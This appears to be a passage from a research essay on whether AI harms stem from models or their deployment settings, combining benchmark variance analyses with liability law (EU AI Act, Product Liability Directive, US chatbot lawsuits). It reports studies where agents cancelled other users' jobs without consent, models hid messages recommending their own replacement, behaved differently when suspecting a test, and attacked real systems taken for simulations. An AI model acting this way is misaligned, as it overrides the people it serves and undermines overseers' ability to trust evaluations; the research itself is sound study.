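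Asking the agents to review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. System-safety engineers would have recommended much the same for a team of people. These experiments are probably the best support for the system-safety claim from AI research, because the researchers changed only the organisation around the model and the outcome became much more dangerous.

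The agents in those teams shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead studied agents that each served a different person but had to share something, such as a clinic's calendar or a group food order. In tests with five models and 77 scenarios, these teams generally did worse than a single agent serving everybody. The difference was mostly in getting tasks done rather than in safety, but nine scenarios involved requests made for a safety reason, such as eating early because of a medication schedule, and the single agent honoured those more often too.

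Much of the trouble in the group orders came from unread messages. The user's request reached the agent that placed the order in at least 94 per cent of the completed runs, but the agent often checked out before reading it. The researchers reran failed orders with a rule in the ordering software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Claude Opus 5 unchanged, 73 per cent of these reruns honoured the request, compared with 46 per cent of reruns without the rule.

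Even so, models behaved very differently in the same position. When agents had to share a limited computing budget, those running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never did.

### Separating the model from the setting

To find out how much the model and the setting each contribute to unsafe behaviour, researchers have to vary both in the same study. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) comes closest to reporting these shares. It scored 60,112 answers from six models on four safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The models answered either directly or through one of three *scaffolds*, programs that organise a model's work. One let the model use simple tools, one had a second copy criticise the first, and one split each question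 into parts for separate copies to answer.

The choice of benchmark explained 15.1 per cent of the variation in the answers, and the scaffold explained 0.5 per cent. These shares are small because each answer counts as either safe or unsafe, so most of the variation is between individual questions. The published averages allow a rough estimate of the model's share as well. If *p* is the overall proportion of safe answers, then:

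share = variance of the averages ÷ p(1 − p)

Scaffolds: 0.0009 ÷ 0.194 ≈ 0.4 per cent

Models: 0.0023 ÷ 0.205 ≈ 1.1 per cent

The figure for scaffolds is close to Gringras's, which suggests that the method is sound. The figure for models covers the five tested on all four benchmarks. On these tests, the model mattered two or three times as much as the scaffold but far less than the benchmark.

The benchmarks measure different things, including social bias and flattery, so a model's scores on them would differ even if the setting had no effect. We therefore can't conclude that the setting matters about fourteen times as much as the model. The averages also hide effects in opposite directions. On the flattery questions, splitting up the task lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 17 points and raised Llama 4's by 19. Replacing multiple-choice questions with open ones moved the scores on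 three of the safety benchmarks by about 5 to 20 points, but Gringras attributes this to measurement rather than a change in behaviour, because the two formats need different scoring methods.

SayDo allows another rough calculation, because Alt's figures give the rate of dangerous actions for each group of models at both ends of the range.

| | Chat | Simulated robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Three open-weight models | 18% | 83% |
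| Three closed models | 10% | 8% |

The variation among these four numbers divides into a part for the group of models, a part for the setting and a part for the particular combination of the two:

Model group: ((18 + 83) − (10 + 8)) ÷ 4 = 20.75, squared ≈ 431

Setting: ((83 + 8) − (18 + 10)) ÷ 4 = 15.75, squared ≈ 248

Combination: ((83 − 18) − (8 − 10)) ÷ 4 = 16.75, squared ≈ 281

The shares are about 45, 26 and 29 per cent, but they depend heavily on which models Alt tested. Among the three open-weight models alone, the setting accounts for about 87 per cent of the variation. Among the closed models, moving to the robot hardly mattered on average. There is therefore no single true figure for how much unsafe behaviour "comes from the model", just as there is none for a model's breadth until somebody decides which contexts count.

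A better experiment would define a range of models and settings, then sample both from that range before anyone knew the results. It would present the same danger with the same information in settings as different as a chat, a robot and a team, and score them all by the same standard. Much of the method this requires already exists. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces, where a model might hide a message recommending that the company stop using that model. They independently varied twelve features of each workplace, such as whether the model's instructions conflicted with what people wanted.

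Their statistical model has a separate starting level for every pairing of a model with a workplace. To answer the question here, an analyst could split that level into parts:

log-odds of a bad action = μ + a(model) + e(setting) + i(model, setting) + effects of the twelve features

Here μ is the overall level. If the *a* terms varied most, a buyer could rank models by danger before deciding where to use them. If the *e* terms varied most, some settings would be dangerous with almost any model. If the *i* terms varied most, somebody would have to test each model in each setting, as the evidential reading of the system-safety claim predicts. SayDo and the sepsis experiment both suggest that the *i* terms are large. The analyst could check the result by predicting how the models would rank in a setting left out of the analysis.

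Existing results show some regularity in how models respond to their surroundings. Giving a model a goal of its own, or a conflict with people's aims, increased bad behaviour in 92 per cent of the cases where it had a clear effect. The effects of other features varied by developer. For example, adding irrelevant material to the workplace increased bad behaviour in Anthropic's models but reduced it in Meta's.

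Models can respond similarly to the same task and still differ in ways that matter. *Taxi* (2026) studied agents investigating possible security flaws in software. Two different models working on the same flaw scored 0.58 on a measure of behavioural similarity, compared with 0.29 for one model working on two different flaws. But a Claude model and a DeepSeek model could read the same three files in the same order and reach opposite verdicts about whether the flaw was real.

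### Every test is a setting

Every experiment observes a model in some setting. Even a chat window has its own instructions, kind of user and history in the training data. The *a* term in the equation is therefore an average over the settings researchers chose to test. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) analysed dozens of models with both questionnaires and decision tasks, and concluded that much of what researchers have described as a model's character comes from the way they measured it.

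Rare behaviour is a problem even within one setting. Dubiński's team typically asked eight questions a hundred times each. If none of 800 independent answers is misaligned, the true rate could still be almost 0.4 per cent, because at that rate a clean result would happen about one time in twenty:

(1 − 0.00375)⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

In a million similar conversations, that would be 3,750 bad answers. The calculation covers only conversations like those in the test, so it doesn't rule out bad answers triggered by a cue that nobody tried.

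Researchers can look for rare behaviour by making their scenarios more provocative, but the rates they measure then no longer estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no bad behaviour in the first versions of their scenarios and had to revise them until some appeared. They warn that this kind of tuning can mislead researchers about why a model misbehaves. For example, researchers might adjust a scenario in which the model faces replacement until it misbehaves, then remove the threat and see less misbehaviour. They may conclude that the model was protecting itself, when almost any change to such a carefully tuned scenario would have reduced the rate. To limit this problem, Järviniemi's team made their adjustments on randomly chosen versions of each scenario and randomly chosen models.

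Models also sometimes suspect that they are being tested. In SayDo, the visible reasoning suggested this in 19 per cent of the hazardous runs that needed only a single answer and in 6 per cent of those in which the model controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek's model acted dangerously in 24 per cent of the runs in which it seemed to suspect a test and in 39 per cent of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since an obvious danger could both make a scene look like a test and make it easier to handle safely. If the suspicion did cause it, such tests understate how often the model would do harm in a real kitchen or laboratory. Models can also mistake a real setting for a test, as when Claude models in Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises attacked real systems that they had taken for simulated ones.

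## Who is responsible for controlling the hazard

If a model's unsafe behaviour depends partly on its training and partly on its setting, more than one party could have prevented it. The developer chose the training, another company may have chosen the tools and permissions, and a user gave the instructions. The system-safety claim does not settle which of them should have acted, but people have confidently drawn opposite conclusions from it.

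### One claim, two conclusions

In September 2022, OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that its language model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, but that people could use its capabilities in high-risk ways. Time magazine revealed the paper the following year. In 2024, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, made a similar argument against SB 1047. The California bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harms and let the state sue them if they failed. Ng wrote that nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its electric motor, and cited Narayanan and Kapoor in support. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it applied regardless of whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment.

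Dobbe starts from the same premise but reaches almost the opposite conclusion, doubting that people should rely on general models for anything safety-critical. Taken strictly, this reasoning would mean that a developer could not release a model until someone had analysed the settings in which people would use it.

Excusing the developer and forbidding the release each require an extra premise. The first assumes that people answer only for dangers contained in the thing they made. But a shop that sells fireworks to a six-year-old is to blame even if the fireworks are well made and the danger comes from a child using them. The second assumes that nobody may sell a product without showing that it is safe in every use, which would also rule out selling ladders and kitchen knives.

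### Blaming the nearest person

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a *moral crumple zone*, in which a human operator absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, but the control panel light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed it had closed and cut back the emergency cooling water. In Leveson's terms, the panel gave them a false process model, and many people blamed them for acting on it.

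Dobbe applies the idea to the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which warned that a malfunctioning model can cause serious harm even when its users intend none. Dobbe objects to describing such harm as unintended from the user's point of view, and argues that whoever develops or deploys the system should be responsible for preventing the malfunction, since ordinary users cannot be expected to notice it and developers can foresee it once they know about it.

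An office manager who approves an agent's four hundred file deletions a day could easily become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over. If checking a file takes three minutes, checking all of them would take 20 hours. The manager has the authority to refuse any deletion and would look responsible for a lost drawing, but could not have done the checking that the arrangement assumes.

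Some users deserve blame, such as one who deliberately removes a safeguard, but it depends on what the person knew and had time to do. When a family sued OpenAI over the suicide of a teenager in California, the company told the court that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025). Elish's argument does not refute that defence, but it suggests asking what OpenAI could have foreseen about teenagers in distress, and what it could have done for them, before treating misuse as settling who is responsible.

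### The cheapest way to prevent the harm

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that when several people could each have prevented an accident, its cost should fall on the one who could have done so most cheaply, now often called the *least-cost avoider*. That person then has a reason to take precautions only when they cost less than the expected loss. The aim is to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them.

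Suppose a developer sells a model to companies that use it to answer their customers' messages. The figures in this example are invented. In 5 per cent of deployments, a stranger can trick the model into revealing somebody's address. The expected loss in each affected deployment is £3,000 over the model's life. The developer can remove the problem everywhere by retraining the model for £2 million. Alternatively, a company can spend £100 to check whether it is affected and, if it is, £400 to install a filter.

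| | 100 deployments | 50,000 deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody does anything (expected loss) | £15,000 | £7,500,000 |
| The developer retrains the model | £2,000,000 | £2,000,000 |
| Every company installs a filter | £40,000 | £20,000,000 |
| Every company checks, and 5% install a filter | £12,000 | £6,000,000 |

With 100 deployments, the companies are the least-cost avoiders. With 50,000, the developer is, although the model and its fault are exactly the same. The developer's solution becomes cheaper once the number of deployments exceeds:

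£2,000,000 ÷ (£100 + 0.05 × £400) ≈ 16,700

The companies would spend most of their money finding out whether they have a problem. If the developer could spend £200,000 on tests and a notice that let every company see immediately whether it was affected, 2,500 companies would install filters for a total of £1 million. The combined cost would be £1.2 million, less than either side would spend by acting alone. Safety manuals for car parts that suppliers develop out of context divide the work in much the same way.

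The calculation assumes that everyone takes the precautions that are worth taking. A fraudster won't install a filter, so for deliberate misuse the choice is between the developer, the companies that provide access and the people who defend the target. A court would also have trouble finding the real figures, because the developer knows most about the cost of retraining and has a reason to exaggerate it. The cheapest solution may also be unfair. The person whose address leaked could have avoided the harm by never contacting the company, and if that were the cheapest precaution, the victim would bear the loss under this principle.

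### Where the danger is, where to stop it and who pays

Arguments about responsibility often treat three questions as one: where the hazard lies, where a safeguard would work best, and who must pay for the harm. In the case of the architecture practice, Leveson would locate the hazard in the shared drive, which no longer holds a recoverable copy of a needed drawing. The best safeguard might be a setting that the storage company controls. The model's developer could still have to pay if it had promised customers that its agent never deleted originals.

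Nuclear law separates liability from causation more sharply. Under the international conventions on nuclear accidents, the operator of a plant is liable for almost all the damage to the public, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. Victims have only one company to sue, and suppliers do not each need insurance against the same disaster. Engineers can still trace the accident to the part, and the best precaution may be for the supplier to redesign it.

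Who can control a hazard and who should pay for the harm are separate questions, but their answers influence each other. A company that expects to pay has a reason to look for safeguards, and a court may hesitate to make a company pay for harm it could not have prevented. Even so, showing that a hazard is a state of the whole system does not by itself show that the maker of any part should be excused from paying.

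### Europe's AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, was close to the system-safety claim. It sorted AI systems mainly by *intended purpose*, which the Act defines as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. Software that ranked job applicants would face strict duties, while a spam filter using similar techniques would face almost none. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during negotiations over the law. People could use the chatbot for nearly anything, so it was hard to fit into a list of purposes.

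The final Act of 2024 therefore has separate rules for *general-purpose AI models*, which show "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be part of many different downstream systems. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) interprets this broadly enough to include a model that handles only biology, if it can do tasks as different as solving chemical synthesis equations and drawing up treatment plans. The Act still treats a model as a component. According to one of its recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles), models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further parts, such as a user interface, to become AI systems.

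The heavier duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, which the Act defines as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". *High-impact capabilities* are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that use the models.

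This seems to make the danger a property of the model, even though the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparing a model with the most advanced ones. A model that matched the best in 2024 may fall well short of the best in 2026, and so no longer meet the definition, without having changed. The Act's threshold for training computation is more stable, since later releases cannot alter how much computation went into an earlier model.

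The duties are also divided between the developer of a general-purpose model and the companies that build on it. Every developer has to give those companies enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, with some exceptions for open-source models. If a model has systemic risk, its developer must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. A company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants takes over the duties for that high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider has to help with information and documents, unless it has clearly ruled out such a change.

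In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, known as the digital omnibus, that would postpone many duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. The proposal did not change the definition of systemic risk. It would also have the Commission's AI Office supervise most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which makes sense when one company is both supplier and integrator.

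### Capabilities, propensities and context in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. Its safety and security chapter groups the sources of systemic risk under three headings. *Capabilities* include carrying out cyberattacks and evading human oversight. *Propensities* include discriminatory bias, resistance to having goals changed, and collusion with other models. The third heading, *affordances* (what the model's surroundings allow it to do) and other circumstances, covers access to tools, the amount of human oversight, the number of users, and whether attackers or defenders gain more from the technology.

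The Code's drafters could draw up this list without deciding whether danger belongs to the model or the setting. Gipiškis and colleagues define a risk source as something that can give rise to risk "alone or in combination", and note that other standards call much the same thing a hazard. By this definition, an ability to write attack code can be a risk source even though it causes harm only with a target and an attacker.

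The Code nevertheless makes the developer responsible for analyzing all three. Under the Code, the developer's tests should match the tools the model is expected to have in use and the skill attackers could realistically bring. This is reasonable for a company that runs its own chatbot and can see how people use it. But a company that publishes a model for anyone to download can only estimate the settings in which it will be used, and has no control over them after release.

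The developer also proposes which risks are acceptable. Gipiškis and colleagues consider this perhaps the hardest step for general-purpose models, because it combines technical and moral judgement. They argue that a company's safety engineers and managers should find out what society as a whole would accept, rather than settle the moral part themselves. In older industries, an engineer can often look up an approved limit, but nobody has agreed on such limits for the most advanced models.

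Commenting on a draft of the Code, Dobbe objected that its drafters had put technical and non-technical measures in separate working groups, although accidents come from the interaction between the two. Dobbe also expected product-safety standards to favour large technology companies, which would benefit from certifying a general model once for everybody. The final Code partly addresses the complaint about interaction, because its list includes oversight and other features of the setting. But a developer's assessment of typical settings still differs greatly from Leveson's practice of starting with a particular system.

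### Software as a product in Europe

The AI Act requires companies to take certain precautions. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive governs who compensates people after an injury. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Injured people have to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless.

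The directive expressly defines software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. It also covers components, tangible or not, so a model inside a medical app would probably count as a component. If a defective component makes a product defective, the victim can claim against the maker of the component or the maker of the product. The component's maker is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the larger product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. This defence resembles the system-safety claim, but the component's maker has to prove it.

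If the directive had existed and Ariane 5 had injured somebody, a lawyer for the sensor's manufacturer could have tried this defence, arguing that the sensor suited Ariane 4 and that the rocket carrying it had changed. The victim's lawyer could have answered that a sensor that shuts down completely in flight is poorly designed for any rocket.

A court has to judge whether a product is defective by the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account its reasonably foreseeable use. This includes foreseeable misuse, so a developer could not avoid liability merely by declaring a narrow purpose that everyone knew customers would ignore. The court must also consider other products that people can be expected to connect to this one. When the technical evidence is excessively difficult for a victim to obtain or explain, the court can presume a defect if the victim shows that one is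 likely.

However, only people can claim under the directive, not companies, and they can claim for lost data only if nobody used it for professional purposes. Someone whose agent destroyed the family photographs might therefore have a claim, but the architecture practice could not claim for its drawings. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity.

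Harmful information is a harder case because the directive covers medically recognised damage to mental health, which a conversation could cause, but one of its recitals excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer had meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product under the old directive. Courts will have to decide whether to treat a chatbot that gives the same advice as software, which is a product, or as information, which is not.

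### Whether a chatbot is a product in the United States

American courts face a similar problem. *Strict product liability* makes the seller of a defective product pay for the harm it causes, even without proof of carelessness, but it generally applies to goods rather than services. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), it is unclear whether strict liability extends to language models, because courts have typically viewed software as a service.

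The best-known ruling came from a federal court in Florida in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother had sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. According to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company argued that product liability law did not apply to a service or to "intangible content and ideas". Judge Anne Conway decided that the app was a product for the purposes of claims about its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. The alleged design defects included the failure to check users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems and the characters' human mannerisms.

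That distinction works well for a missing age check, which has nothing to do with what a character says, but it is less clear for the mannerisms. Developers give a model its manner of speaking largely through training, but users encounter it only in the model's words, so the same sentence can be both evidence of a design choice and an expression of an idea.

The ruling also addressed the liability of component makers. The mother had sued Google as well, alleging that the app's underlying model began there and that Google had provided essential computing. Conway held that Google would not be liable merely because Character Technologies had used similar technology that Google had made public. But a component's maker can be liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product that became defective as a result.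 Conway found that the mother had alleged enough for her claims against Google to continue. Google disagreed with the ruling. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a spokesperson denied that the company had made or run the app "or any component part of it".

Conway distinguished Google's help from Twitter's service to terrorists, which the Supreme Court had considered in an earlier case. Twitter had offered them the same service as everyone else, whereas Google had allegedly adapted its services to Character Technologies' needs. This part of the ruling concerned whether Google had knowingly assisted a wrong, not whether it had made a defective component. On that issue, a developer that sells the same model to everyone on standard terms might be less likely to be held liable than one that helps a particular customer, even though the developer that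 helps has more chance to notice a hazard. Such a rule could discourage the cooperation between suppliers and integrators that safety engineers recommend.

On the separate question of whether the defendants were careless, the judge reasoned that they had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk. This reasoning concerns who could have prevented the harm more than whether the danger was in the software. But at that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Character.AI has since settled (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*), so no jury decided whether the allegations were true.

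The question is now before a state court in San Francisco, which agreed in February 2026 to coordinate twelve cases against OpenAI. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI released it without adequate testing of its "sycophantic design", meaning its tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The court's order is titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), but the title does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI has called it a "software based service". National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that this description would decide the matter if a court accepted it.

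That prediction seems too strong, because a company can be careless in providing a service. In March 2026 a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed addictive features that harmed young users. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, the court would not extend product liability to social media, and the plaintiffs won on negligence instead. OpenAI could similarly avoid product liability and still be found negligent.

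The National Law Review raises another difficulty. Plaintiffs often have to show that a safer design was feasible, but nobody can trace a model's answer to a particular piece of programming. A plaintiff might not need to find the faulty code, though, because records like those of Anthropic's choice between two versions of Claude Mythos 5 could show that a developer had an alternative.

Several other cases concern what a company knew about its users. After a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, a victim's family sued OpenAI. Their claims included *negligent entrustment*, the rule that makes someone liable for, say, lending a car to a drunk friend. The danger comes from the combination of car and driver, so the lender can be liable even if the car works perfectly, because they knew about the driver. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports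 that OpenAI asked a Florida court in September 2026 to dismiss a suit over the shooting. OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If the facts support it, this is a better defence than saying that software is harmless by itself, because it addresses what OpenAI could have done.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida was the first, on 1 June 2026, and is trying to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that these eight suits shared lawyers and long identical passages. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* reported that the families in the San Francisco litigation were still waiting to learn whether the law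 could hold the company responsible.

Congress could settle part of the question before the courts do. A bipartisan group of senators wants to make both the makers and the users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable when someone misuses them, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. A court would then not have to choose one culprit, but it would still have to divide the damages between the developer, who could have changed the model, and the user, who decided what to do with it.
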